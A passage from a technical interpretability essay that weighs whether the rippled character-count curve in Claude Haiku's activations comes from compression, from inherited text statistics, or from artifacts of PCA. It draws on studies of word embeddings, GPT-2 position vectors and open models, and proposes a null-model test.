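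### A sharp peak costs ringing

The truncated curve is optimal only if the target is the narrow band and the error measure is squared error. Squared error gives a pair of counts 60 characters apart as much weight as a pair of neighbours, although the exact similarity between counts that far apart matters little for determining whether a word fits.

Different choices can remove the ringing. In the same five dimensions as the truncated circle, and with the same waves, one can give the counts the similarity

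3/8 + (1/2) cos φ + (1/8) cos 2φ.

This equals the fourth power of cos(φ/2), so it is never negative and falls steadily to the far side of the circle. The table compares the two codes.

| Steps apart | Truncated band | Code without ringing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 44 | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The code without ringing has a blunter peak. Its similarity takes 27 steps to drop to one half, compared with 19 for the truncated band. Its neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart instead of 3.4, which is no better than a plain circle. Tapering a filter involves the same tradeoff, since it suppresses the ringing but widens the peak.

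Compression produces ringing only if the network is also under enough pressure towards a sharp peak to put a lot of weight on the fast waves. Line breaking plausibly supplies that pressure, because a single character can decide whether a word fits.

If successive layers refine the count within roughly the same few dimensions, they should shift weight from the slow waves to the fast ones, and the rings should grow as the peak narrows. Gurnee and colleagues trained count probes on Haiku's residual stream after each of its first four layers (0 to 3) and plotted how similar the probes for counts 30, 60, 90 and 120 were to all the others. The central peak narrowed and the secondary rings grew with each layer.

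Attention heads in the first two layers produce the sharpening. The main heads in layer 0 each write along a nearly straight line, and their outputs add up to form the curve. Heads in layer 1 read this first estimate and write curved outputs. Five layer-0 heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

The rings are more informative than the narrower peak, which would prove little by itself because any representation of the count should sharpen as the estimate improves. In a network with plenty of room for the count, the band could narrow while the tails stayed flat, but in Haiku the tails became more pronounced. If these comparisons used the complete probe vectors, this is the best evidence for compression in the study so far.

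However, probe vectors are classifier weights rather than activations. Training a classifier with 150 competing outputs raises the weights for one count by lowering the weights for others. This tends to centre the weight vectors on zero, which can explain the negative similarities but not the second rise. Training also favours whatever separates a count from its neighbours, so it may exaggerate the fast waves. Plotting the mean activations at each layer in the same way would be a cleaner test.

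### Whether training does this

Training a language model minimises its error in predicting the next token, not squared differences from a table of similarities, and it applies no forces to counts. The simulation has the forces it needs built in, attraction between near counts and repulsion between far ones, and these are the banded pattern in another form. Neither construction shows that training pushes a model towards that pattern or keeps the count in so few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues don't measure how much Haiku would lose by using a seventh or a twentieth dimension for the count, so the argument relies on the reasonable but untested assumption that dimensions are scarce.

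Prieto and colleagues tested part of this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained autoencoders, which pass their input through a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct it, on 12 quantities arranged in a cycle so that neighbours tended to vary together. A purely linear autoencoder learned the top principal components, as theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues' derivation also keeps only the top components, but in this experiment the truncation resulted from training rather than from a researcher's choice.

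A second set of autoencoders had a ReLU at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They learned the same circular arrangement as the linear ones when the narrow layer had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they instead arranged the quantities in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each quantity then produced a negative signal in its partner's output, which the ReLU removed. With twelve dimensions, each quantity had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

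These networks therefore learn the rippled arrangement when they have very few dimensions relative to the number of features, and can compress in another way when they have more. Haiku, with 150 counts in about six dimensions, is well towards the low end of that range. Prieto and colleagues also explain why a network might keep the rippled arrangement. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the principal-component solution because its squared weights sum to only the number of dimensions used, while those of a solution that relies on the ReLU sum to nearly the number of features.

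Both kinds of autoencoder were trained to minimise squared error, though, which is the assumption that most needs testing. The researchers also set the width of the narrow layer, whereas nobody limited Haiku to six dimensions for counting. The cyclic pattern came from the data, so it remains unclear how much compression contributes to the shape.

Evidence from an actual language model is weaker. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on line breaks by training a small set of added weights, which reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the relevant part of the activations before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. If pressure for accuracy makes the count curve sharper, one might have expected a larger change.

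But the experiment is weak evidence either way. A helix winds at a single frequency, so this measure could miss new, faster ripples, or even count them as a worse fit. Most of the improvement may also have come from better estimates of the line width rather than more precise counting. The largest gains were in texts with only one to three earlier lines, where the error fell from 32.9 characters to 6.8. With so few lines, a better width estimate can reduce the error a lot by itself.

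Packing alone also doesn't explain why a single linear map can slide Haiku's whole curve along itself, moving every count forward by about the same amount. The boundary heads need this property to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the tightly bent curves from their simulation generally lack it. Curves built from pure waves have it, because a shift along the range rotates each pair of waves. So either the compression in Haiku is close to the wave-based kind, or the need to compute with the count has helped select the curve's shape.

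### Compression and use are separate claims

The case for compression combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that Haiku stores the count in a few dimensions and that ripples are a by-product. The second is that Haiku uses the ripples. A model could compress the count and then work mainly with the directions that vary slowly with the count. A network might also build ripples because it computes with them, even if it had many dimensions to spare.

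Prieto and colleagues describe a case of this last kind. They trained a network on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations that compression could exploit, yet the network's vectors for the numbers contained circles. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing them lowered it to 3%. The network therefore uses the circles to do the addition, and a shortage of dimensions does not explain them.

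For the counts, the ringing looks like a drawback, but the ripple directions are useful because they hold most of the extra resolution that justifies the curve. In the truncated circle, the two-cycle waves account for 79% of the squared distance between neighbouring counts. Gurnee and colleagues say that the ringing does little harm when the model compares counts with line widths, because the step that turns attention scores into shares of attention favours the highest score and suppresses the smaller rings.

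If Haiku's curve works in the same way, removing the fast directions should leave the model able to estimate its position in the line roughly but bad at distinguishing 41 characters from 44. It would still break lines in roughly the right place, and most of its errors would be on words that fit or overrun by only a few characters.

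## The view that the curve is inherited from regularities in the data

The compression account explains why a network with too few dimensions would bend a band of similar vectors into a rippled curve, but it doesn't explain much about where the band comes from. A third view is that the band comes from regularities in the training text. The curve would then exist in the model before any projection, for much the same reason that "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and it need not help the model calculate anything.

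### From co-occurrence to waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Older systems such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often words appear near each other.

The argument begins with a regularity in text. After adjusting for how common each month's name is, "January" and "February" appear near each other about as often as "November" and "December" do. This adjusted frequency depends on the interval between the two months, not on where they fall in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

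They measure how strongly words i and j attract each other with

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M is 0 for words that ignore each other, 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict, and −0.67 for words that do so half as often. Training word2vec approximately amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match the table of these values as closely as the available dimensions allow. The best choice uses the table's top eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

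For the twelve months the table is circulant, so its eigenvectors are the waves of the truncation derivation. Up to a common factor, month m has the coordinates

√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The first pair of waves forms a circle. The second pair completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle. In this theory, the ripples are the faster waves.

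Years don't form a circle, so Karkada and colleagues solve that case separately. They assume that co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval, which fits the Wikipedia statistics for both months and years. The coordinates are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. This is mathematically the same problem as the horseshoes in the House votes, and the same decay rate gives the same two leading waves.

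So far the theory predicts ripple directions but no ringing. If the embedding has enough dimensions, the dot products reproduce the co-occurrence table, whose exponential decay never rebounds. Ringing would require either co-occurrence statistics that fall and rise again or an embedding too small to hold all the waves. The second possibility is another case of compression, in which the text determines which band of frequencies is kept.

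The exponential form also limits how compact the curve can be. Six components can hold at most 91% of the variance, a limit approached when the decay is very slow and the curve resembles a random walk. In Haiku's count curve, six components hold 95%. The difference could come from miscounts that blur the averages, a similarity function with a more rounded peak, or compression.

### Tests on words and language models

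Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve, and pairs of components traced the predicted Lissajous curves. The theory predicted the waves' wavelengths and relative sizes fairly accurately, but usually not their absolute sizes.

The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so much material on those years that they break the translation symmetry. The kinks are better evidence than the smooth part of the curve that the curve is inherited from the data, since neither PCA nor a shortage of dimensions would produce kinks at the war years in particular.

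They also prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, with phrases such as "In the year 1776" and took the residual stream at the last token. The months and years had the expected shapes here too. But PCA gives similar curves for almost any smooth, ordered code, so this match is much weaker evidence about the origin of the shape. The similarity table for years also had bright stripes away from the diagonal that were unrelated to ringing. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors.

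Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months still form a circle without data on how often they occur together. They set every entry for a pair of months to 0 in the co-occurrence table for Wikipedia, then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted statistics. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited the table and did not retrain a language model.

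Other words still carried the seasonal information. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting 144 entries from a table for 25,000 words barely changes them.

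Limiting the number of dimensions helped the model recover a regularity in the text. In the idealised theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would match the edited table exactly, and the months would look unrelated. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern fills in the missing entries.

### Chords and stars

A circle of months is one case of a more general result. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) prove in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that if a group of transformations, such as transposing chords or rotating the sky, leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the word embeddings must be built from the group's irreducible representations. These are matrices that extend the role of sines and cosines from shifts along a circle to other symmetries.

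They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing or inverting the chords leaves their co-occurrences roughly unchanged. A perfectly symmetric co-occurrence table accounts for 82% of the variance in the actual table. In the leading plane of the embeddings, the chords formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys are related. The chords' predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

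Representations of the sky are a closer parallel to the count curves because they come from large language models. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that several models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found that, in five of the seven models, the later components contain finer waves over the sphere, ordered from slow to fast. These waves are the two-dimensional counterpart of ripples.

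For the language models, though, Storan and colleagues looked for the symmetry in the activations, checking that the similarity between two objects' vectors depends mainly on the angle between the objects in the sky. Any code with that property will have wave-like principal components, wherever it came from. The evidence for inheritance comes from a separate comparison with four stargazing guides. Co-occurrence in the guides varied with angle in nearly the same way as similarity in Mistral Large 2 (a correlation of 0.95). Storan and colleagues had picked these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word statistics tracked positions in the sky. A general corpus 130 times larger showed almost no such relation. They also say that extending the theorems from word embeddings to a language model's activations rests on an empirical premise.

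### Distance along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) relates distances along such a curve to distances between the values it represents. It treats a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years of a century, and assumes that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls as the distance between the values grows. If this similarity is about 1 − c·d² for two values a short distance d apart, with c constant, then the gap between their vectors is about √(2c)·d, because the squared gap between vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. Adding up many small gaps shows that the length of the curve between two values is proportional to the distance between the values.

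This result does not depend on how similarity behaves at long range. Length along the curve still measures the feature correctly even if the curve bends back towards itself and the similarities oscillate. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, Modell and colleagues found that cosine similarity stopped tracking distance for dates far apart, but length along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the interval between dates.

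The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 fit a logarithmic scale rather than an even one. Their correlation with the logarithm of 2019 (the year of GPT-2's release) minus the year was 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. This conflicts with the simplest form of inheritance, in which only the interval between two years matters, although stretching the scale restores the symmetry. Haiku's counts may need a similar rescaling, since the widening band suggests that high counts are packed more closely along the curve.

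Bending the curve may help a model even if the order of the points comes from the text, and Modell and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The next layer of a network starts with linear operations, which can extract little more than the value itself from a gentle arc. If the curve has further coordinates proportional to the square and the cube of the value, a linear operation can produce any cubic function of the value.

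### Curves from features that fire together

The theories above concern the directions of vectors. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that a curve can appear even when the directions are ignored. They assume that a representation is a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction and strength, and run PCA on the strengths alone.

In one example, Peng and colleagues picked twelve month-related features for the 366 dates of a leap year from a dictionary of 131,072 that they had trained on one of Google's embedding models. PCA on the strengths of those twelve features produced a curve much like the one from the full embeddings. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. They chose the features by exploratory inspection, so the examples show that overlapping activity can produce a curve, but not how often it does.

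Haiku's ten count features also overlap, so their averages could form a rippled curve even if the feature directions were all perpendicular. But the averages would not ring, because feature strengths are never negative and single bumps that overlap less and less produce no second rise. Gurnee and colleagues report ringing among the feature directions themselves, which could not occur if those directions were perpendicular.

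Peng and colleagues argue that correlated directions often result from a dictionary that merges several true features into one, because it is too small or allows too few features to be active at once. Among their features for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when they enlarged the dictionary from about 33,000 features to 131,072 and allowed more of them to be active. If the same is true of Haiku, a better dictionary should remove the ringing among the count features. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used already has 10 million features, so its size is probably not the cause, but the limit on active features could be. Neither would explain ringing in the mean activations, which don't depend on a dictionary.

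### A count is not a word

The co-occurrence theorem doesn't apply directly to character counts, because a table of word co-occurrences has an entry for a word like "August" but none for a count of 42. The count depends on the place in the line, so "called" may end at character 42 in one line and at character 17 in the next. Haiku has to compute the count by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.

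One could label every token with its count and treat the labels as words. Tokens close together in a line have counts a few characters apart, so the labels would co-occur in a band. The count resets at each line break, so in text wrapped at 80 characters, counts near 80 would often appear next to counts near 1. This would tend to join the ends of the curve, though a mixture of widths would blur the join. More importantly, word2vec learns the co-occurrence table because it is trained to predict words from their neighbours, whereas a language model is not trained to predict these labels.

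The explanation for the edited month table is a better way to argue that the curve is inherited. A season is a hidden variable rather than a word, and it makes some words more likely and others less. Position in a line could play the same role, but it affects far fewer words than season does. In wrapped prose, it strongly affects the chance of a line break and makes long words somewhat rarer near the margin, but hardly affects other words. If a count's vector reflects what tends to come next, it mostly reflects how likely a line break is, which depends on the line width as well as the count. This makes it hard to tell whether the model inherited the curve from the data or formed it by learning the task.

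The theorem fits GPT-2's position vectors more naturally. Each position has its own learned vector, as each word does, and distance plausibly determines how strongly two tokens depend on each other. The theorem would still need a new proof, because GPT-2 doesn't learn its position vectors by matching a co-occurrence table.

There is also evidence that factors other than text statistics shape such geometry. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, found waves in all the models it examined, but a geometry in which linear methods can separate the numbers appeared only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. In models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determined whether waves appeared. When a sum spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a remainder after division by 1,000, which produces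 circles.

### A curve the model may not use

On the other two views, the network uses these vectors to count, whether or not it has compressed them. The whole curve could be unused only on the inheritance view. It could account for a lot of the variance, and even have ripples in the full vectors, and researchers could still remove it without changing the model's output.

Evidence that Haiku uses its count curve would not refute the view that the curve is inherited, because that view allows the model to use the curve but doesn't require it. Karkada and colleagues expect language models to use inherited curves, and they cite line breaking as an example. Evidence that Haiku doesn't use its count curve would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the model bends the curve to gain resolution.

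A good linear probe score doesn't show that the model uses the curve, because a probe would read the count from an inherited curve almost as well as from one built for counting. Half a cycle of a sine wave, from trough to peak, is so nearly straight that a linear fit on its value explains 98.6% of the variance in position.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to have an unused circle of this kind for the months of the year. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February, although turning the circle halfway round would also give the answer. When they moved the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the sum (or the sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

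The model does the addition at the last token of the question, in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find the circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. The model uses other circles for the sum. A group of 28 neurons computes it with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other periods, which suit decimal arithmetic and have no special connection to a twelve-month year. A circular plot of the months would therefore have suggested the wrong method of addition, though the circle may still help with converting the sum back into a month or with some other task.

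The evidence is less clear for character counts. Todd and colleagues report that removing the helix frame (the sine, cosine and straight-axis directions for the count) from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on line breaking within the usual range of widths, though errors grew as lines got longer.

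## Whether the ripples exist before any projection

The most direct way to test the artifact view is to compute the cosine similarity between the full vectors for two counts, before any projection. If the network stores a plain band, the similarity should fall as the difference between the counts grows and then stay flat.

### Similarities between complete vectors

Gurnee and colleagues computed cosine similarities for Haiku's mean activations, probe weights and count-feature directions, and found ringing in all three. The paper mentions no projection before this step, so the cosines presumably come from complete vectors.

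The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers subtracted the overall average from the count means before computing the cosines. It mentions centring only in a later step, which combines the vectors for characters remaining with those for the length of the next word. They probably centred the count means too. Residual-stream vectors tend to share a large common part that pushes uncentred cosines towards 1, so many negative cosines would be odd without centring. If they did centre the means, the first dip below zero is weak evidence of ripples, because centring alone can produce it.

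The rebound is harder to explain away. Let s(i, j) be the original dot product of the vectors for counts i and j, let r(i) be the average of row i in the table of dot products, and let g be the average of the whole table. Centring changes the dot product to

s(i, j) − r(i) − r(j) + g.

Suppose the original similarity depends only on the distance between two counts, never rises with distance, and levels off at zero. Then r(i) + r(j) is always larger than g, even for two counts at opposite ends of the range, where the row averages are smallest. Centring therefore makes every pair that started at zero negative, and dividing by the vectors' lengths to get a cosine doesn't change the sign. This means that centring a plain band can't make the similarity between distant counts positive.

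Haiku's band widens with the count, which weakens this guarantee. Low counts then have few close neighbours and small row averages, so centring can leave two unrelated low counts with a slightly positive similarity. Suppose the band's width grows in proportion to the count plus ten, so that for a count of 45 similarity reaches zero about 14 characters below and 19 above. After centring, some counts' similarities dip below zero and then rise above it towards the start of the line, but only to about 0.05. Towards higher counts, they never return to zero. Haiku's extra bands run along both sides of the diagonal, and this effect doesn't reproduce that pattern. Gurnee and colleagues don't state how high the similarity rebounds, though, and a number would help.

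The three sets of vectors have different weaknesses. The means pick up anything else that varies with the count, such as line width. Training pushes the probe weights apart. The feature directions need no averaging by count, but they depend on how the dictionary splits up the activations. None of these weaknesses would obviously produce a second rise at a similar place in all three sets. The probe weights are also less compact than the means, since six components capture 82% of their variance, compared with 95% for the means. The probe weights still show ripples, even though this leaves more room for fast waves to cancel the slow ones.

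Haiku's probes for the row and column numbers of large markdown tables also show ringing. But all of these measurements come from one model whose weights aren't public. T-Tech and Todd et al. describe the count curves of open models mainly through PCA. Computing the same cosines for Llama-3.1-8B would take little work.

### How much variance six components would hold anyway

The 95% figure is separate evidence that Haiku packs its counts into a small space only if an unpacked code would give a different figure.

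Take the circle of 150 counts again, with similarity that falls in a straight line to zero at w steps. The eigenvalues are

λₖ = (1/w) · [sin(πkw/150) / sin(πk/150)]².

The eigenvalues add up to 150, and centring removes λ₀, which equals w. The top six remaining components are the sine and cosine waves with one, two and three cycles. For the 10-step band, they account for 40% of the variance, as before. For a 25-step band, the three largest remaining eigenvalues are 22.8, 17.1 and 10.1. Each occurs twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine, so the six components account for 100 of the remaining 125, or 80%.

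A peak's shape, as well as its width, affects how many fast waves are needed to build it. A straight-sided peak needs many because it comes to a sharp point, while a bell curve needs far fewer.

| Similarity before centring | Steps to fall to one half | Variance in six components |
|---|---|---|
| Straight sides, zero at 10 steps | 5 | 40% |
| Straight sides, zero at 25 steps | 12.5 | 80% |
| Straight sides, zero at 50 steps | 25 | 90% |
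| Straight sides, zero at 75 steps | 37.5 | 93% |
| Bell curve | 10 | 75% |
| Bell curve | 16.5 | 95% |

None of these codes uses packing or has negative similarities before centring. The last one matches Haiku's figure exactly. So 95% is impressive if Haiku's natural band is ten steps wide, but not if it is a bell curve that takes 16 or 17 steps to fall by half.

Haiku's own features are each active over about 20 characters in the middle of a line, which suggests a fairly wide band. Ten of them reproduce the count curve closely, so the curve would take up only about ten dimensions even if all the features were perpendicular. The width of the features would then explain most of the reduction from 150 dimensions, and packing would be needed only to explain the drop from about ten dimensions to about six.

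The width of the observed band doesn't show whether the ripples exist before projection, because packing also widens a band. In the first worked example, truncation to five dimensions moved the half-way point from 5 steps to 19. A wide band in Haiku could come from a code that was always wide or from a narrow one that the network has packed into fewer dimensions. These can be distinguished by their tails, since after centring the bell-curve code's cosines level off at about −0.3, while a packed code's cosines rise again. The variance figure therefore can't be interpreted without the cosines, and it adds little to them.

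Comparisons between models give another reason not to rely on the share of variance in a few components. In T-Tech's measurements, three components account for 98.2% of the variance of the count means in Gemma-3-4B, the highest share of the seven models, but the best linear probe for the count explains only 49% of the variance in the count. In Gemma-2-9B, three components account for less, 93.9%, and the probe explains 87%. If concentrating the variance served precise counting, the probe would be expected to do better in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises only from 97.1% with three components to 98.0% with six, so any fast ripples it has must be small.

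### GPT-2's stored position vectors

GPT-2 stores one position vector for each of the 1,024 places a token can occupy in its input, so these vectors are free of the blurring that averaging causes. The model adds the vector for a token's position to the token's own vector before the first layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each position vector has 768 coordinates.

*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) reports that three principal components explain about 90% of the variance of the position embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 model, and that the positions form a helix along those components. Yedidia left out position 0, which is always an outlier. The same plot for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford researchers, showed a clear helix in all but the largest, GPT-2 XL. In OpenAI's models, the helix is irregular at the start. Dropping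 the first 100 positions removed the irregularity and substantially raised the share of variance that three components explain, but it made little difference to Stanford's models.

A helix in a plot of three principal components could be an artifact, because PCA can produce waves from a smooth code. It is also unsurprising for three components to explain 90% of the variance in such a code. The difference in loops between models is harder to attribute to PCA. Stanford's helices have more loops than OpenAI's, although both cover the same 1,024 positions. If similarity simply decayed with distance, PCA would put the slowest waves first in every model, and the number of loops would hardly vary.

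Yedidia also credits earlier observers with two findings about the raw vectors, which don't involve PCA. One observer noticed that many single coordinates, plotted against position, look roughly like a sine wave, whereas a smooth random code would produce coordinates that wander irregularly. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the cosine similarity between two positions' vectors rises and falls periodically as the distance between the positions grows. Changes in the vectors' lengths probably don't explain patterns like these, since Gibson (2025) found that length varies only moderately after the first 100 positions in three sizes of GPT-2.

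So GPT-2's parameters contain an oscillation before anyone averages or projects them. This refutes the broadest version of the artifact view, that such ripples exist only in the analysis. It is weaker evidence about Haiku, because a token's position is a different quantity from a character count and GPT-2 is poor at line breaking. It also doesn't explain why the oscillation is there.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 keeps position in a small space of its own. In reply to a reader, Yedidia plotted the token and position vectors together and found that the token vectors lie mostly outside the three position directions. Some readers suggested that the position vectors curl up because they have to stay well separated without getting far from the origin. Gurnee and colleagues later made much the same argument for counts. This explanation is plausible, but a scatter plot of the trained model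 can't test it.

### Ordered values without ripples

The count curves would be uninteresting if every ordered quantity produced ripples under this analysis. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) applied averaging and PCA to other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets (0 to 10), the indentation level of Python code (0 to 5), the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number.

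For bracket depth and table column, a single component explains over 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers of all three models. Indentation takes two or three components to reach 90%, and table row takes one to four. Number size takes four or five, and the averages don't follow any clear order along them, although a linear probe can partly recover the size, explaining 54% to 69% of the variance on new examples.

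Bassi and Tomar seem to overstate the match when they say that the results for brackets and columns replicate the curved line that Gurnee and colleagues found. A set of points with over 90% of its variance on one axis is close to straight, whereas Haiku's count curve needs six axes to capture 95% of its variance.

The bracket result may not even be a line. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosines show that depth 0 has a direction of its own and that depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier and a tight cluster will always put most of the variance on a single component, the one that joins them. The probes for bracket depth point the same way: they reach at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new examples, so the models may represent the exact depth poorly. (Guessing among 11 depths would give 9%.)

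Something similar may explain a sudden change in Qwen3-4B. At some layer, one component holds at least 95% of the variance for brackets, indentation, table rows and number size. The model is unlikely to arrange all four along straight lines. A single direction with very large activations would produce the same figures and make a poor code look compact. Researchers who report variance shares for count curves should check for this, for example by leaving out the first few counts after a line break.

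These cases show that an ordered quantity doesn't automatically get a band of similar neighbours, but they are less useful for deciding where the ripples come from. PCA produces waves from codes that change smoothly. The clustered codes for bracket depth and the disordered codes for number size don't, so we would expect no ripples in either case even if the ripples were an artifact of PCA. Most of the quantities also have too few values to show much of a wave. Indentation has only six, not enough to trace a curve like Haiku's.

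The table column is the most useful case to compare, because Gurnee and colleagues found ringing for it in Haiku, while Bassi and Tomar found nearly a single axis. But the Haiku result comes from probe weights and larger tables, and Bassi and Tomar's comes from mean activations over at most nine columns. Running both analyses on the same tables would show whether the models themselves differ.

### A null model with the right smoothness

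A researcher could use a language model's own activations to build the null model that the artifact view requires, one that is smooth but has no ringing. They could then run the same analysis on it and measure how large a rebound appears.

The researcher would first measure the smoothness by splitting the tokens at each count into two halves, by document, and comparing the averages from one half with those from the other. Noise that is independent between the halves then adds nothing to the similarities on average. Entries near the table's diagonal show how quickly similarity falls away from it and how much the band of high similarity widens along it.

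Next, the researcher fits a curve to that near part only, and makes it fall to zero and stay there. The researcher then generates random vectors with this pattern of similarity to use as artificial codes, one for each count. To turn the codes into artificial tokens, the researcher adds noise from real tokens, measured as the difference between each token's activation and the average for its count. Each count gets as many artificial tokens as it has real ones, which matters most at high counts, where fewer tokens make the averages noisier. Noise from the same document should stay together, since one passage contributes tokens at many counts.

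Finally, the researcher averages and centres the artificial tokens, computes the cosines, and records the rebound, which is the highest similarity beyond the first trough minus the similarity at the trough. Repeating this a thousand times would show how large a rebound smoothness and noise alone can produce. The researcher can also run PCA on the same data to find out how much of the plotted ripple the projection adds.

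Neuroscientists who worry about similar artifacts sometimes generate surrogate recordings that keep the real data's averages and its correlations across neurons and across time, but are otherwise random. For a count curve, the counterpart of the correlation across time is the table of similarities between counts. The ringing is a feature of that table, so surrogates that preserved the whole table would ring exactly as much as the real data, whatever the cause. The null model therefore has to match the peak, where counts are close together, and leave the similarities between more distant counts free to vary. A reasonable cutoff might be the distance at which similarity has fallen by half, and the researcher should check that the result doesn't depend on the cutoff.

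Chance alone is unlikely to produce much of a rebound. Two unrelated random vectors in 4,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Centring a widening band has a larger effect, about 0.05 in the estimate above. Noise could matter more if most of it lies in a few directions, which the Qwen3-4B results suggest can happen. This is the main reason to take the noise from real activations instead of assuming it is spread evenly.

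Nobody seems to have published this test for a count curve. The closest example involves scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, found a curved, branching map of blood-cell development inside the model and checked it in several ways. Shuffling the data within blocks almost never gave as good a match with the known stages of development (p = 0.0005), and the same analysis failed its quality thresholds when applied to a different biological target.

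These controls are stricter than those in most work on count curves, but none of them matches how smoothly the real data varies along its order. Similar controls for line breaking would therefore not be evidence against the view that projection produces the ripples. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would be good models for a test that matches this smoothness, since their weights are public and linear probes recover the count fairly well from both.

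## Whether the wavelength belongs to the model or to the range analysed

GPT-2's stored position vectors oscillate before projection, and Haiku's mean activations probably do too, but this doesn't settle whether the wavelength is a property of the network. If it is, it shouldn't depend on the range analysed, whereas the waves that PCA produces from a smooth code get longer as that range widens.

### The same period in unrelated models

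T-Tech looked for the count curve in open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The team took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. Model size was a poor predictor of how well a model could predict the line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of them, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. The team attributes this mainly to differences in training data.

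In each model, T-Tech applied the usual averaging and PCA at the layer where a linear probe read the count best. They plotted the mean vectors on the first two components and measured each vector's angle about the centre of the plot. After removing the jumps of 360 degrees, they fitted a straight line to the angles and converted its slope ω (in radians per character) into a period, T = 2π/|ω|.

| Model | Average turn per step | Steps in the main direction | Fitted period | R² of the line |
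|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 99.2% | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 97.7% | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 80.0% | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 57.7% | 177.1 | 0.894 |

The periods are in characters, although the original table labels them as tokens. GPT-2's angle moves backwards on more than 40% of steps, so its period means little. T-Tech also reports that the curve runs clockwise in two of the models and counterclockwise in the other two, but this is not evidence of a difference between the models, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one sign reverses the rotation.

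Todd and colleagues used the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, with their own texts and counts from 1 to 150, and got a period of 154.77. They rounded it to 155 and used it to define their ideal helix.

The periods for Llama, Qwen and Gemma therefore agree to within 1%, and T-Tech points out that they are close to the length of the lines in the experiment. It seems unlikely that three models from three companies each learned a period of about 155 characters, which isn't a common line width. The period more likely comes from something the experiments share, such as the width of the text or the range of counts.

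### What period an open curve would give

To see what the method reports when the code has no period, take the simplest smooth open curve. As in the random walk, its first component is half a cycle of a cosine and its second is a full cycle:

x = a cos(πp/n), y = b cos(2πp/n),

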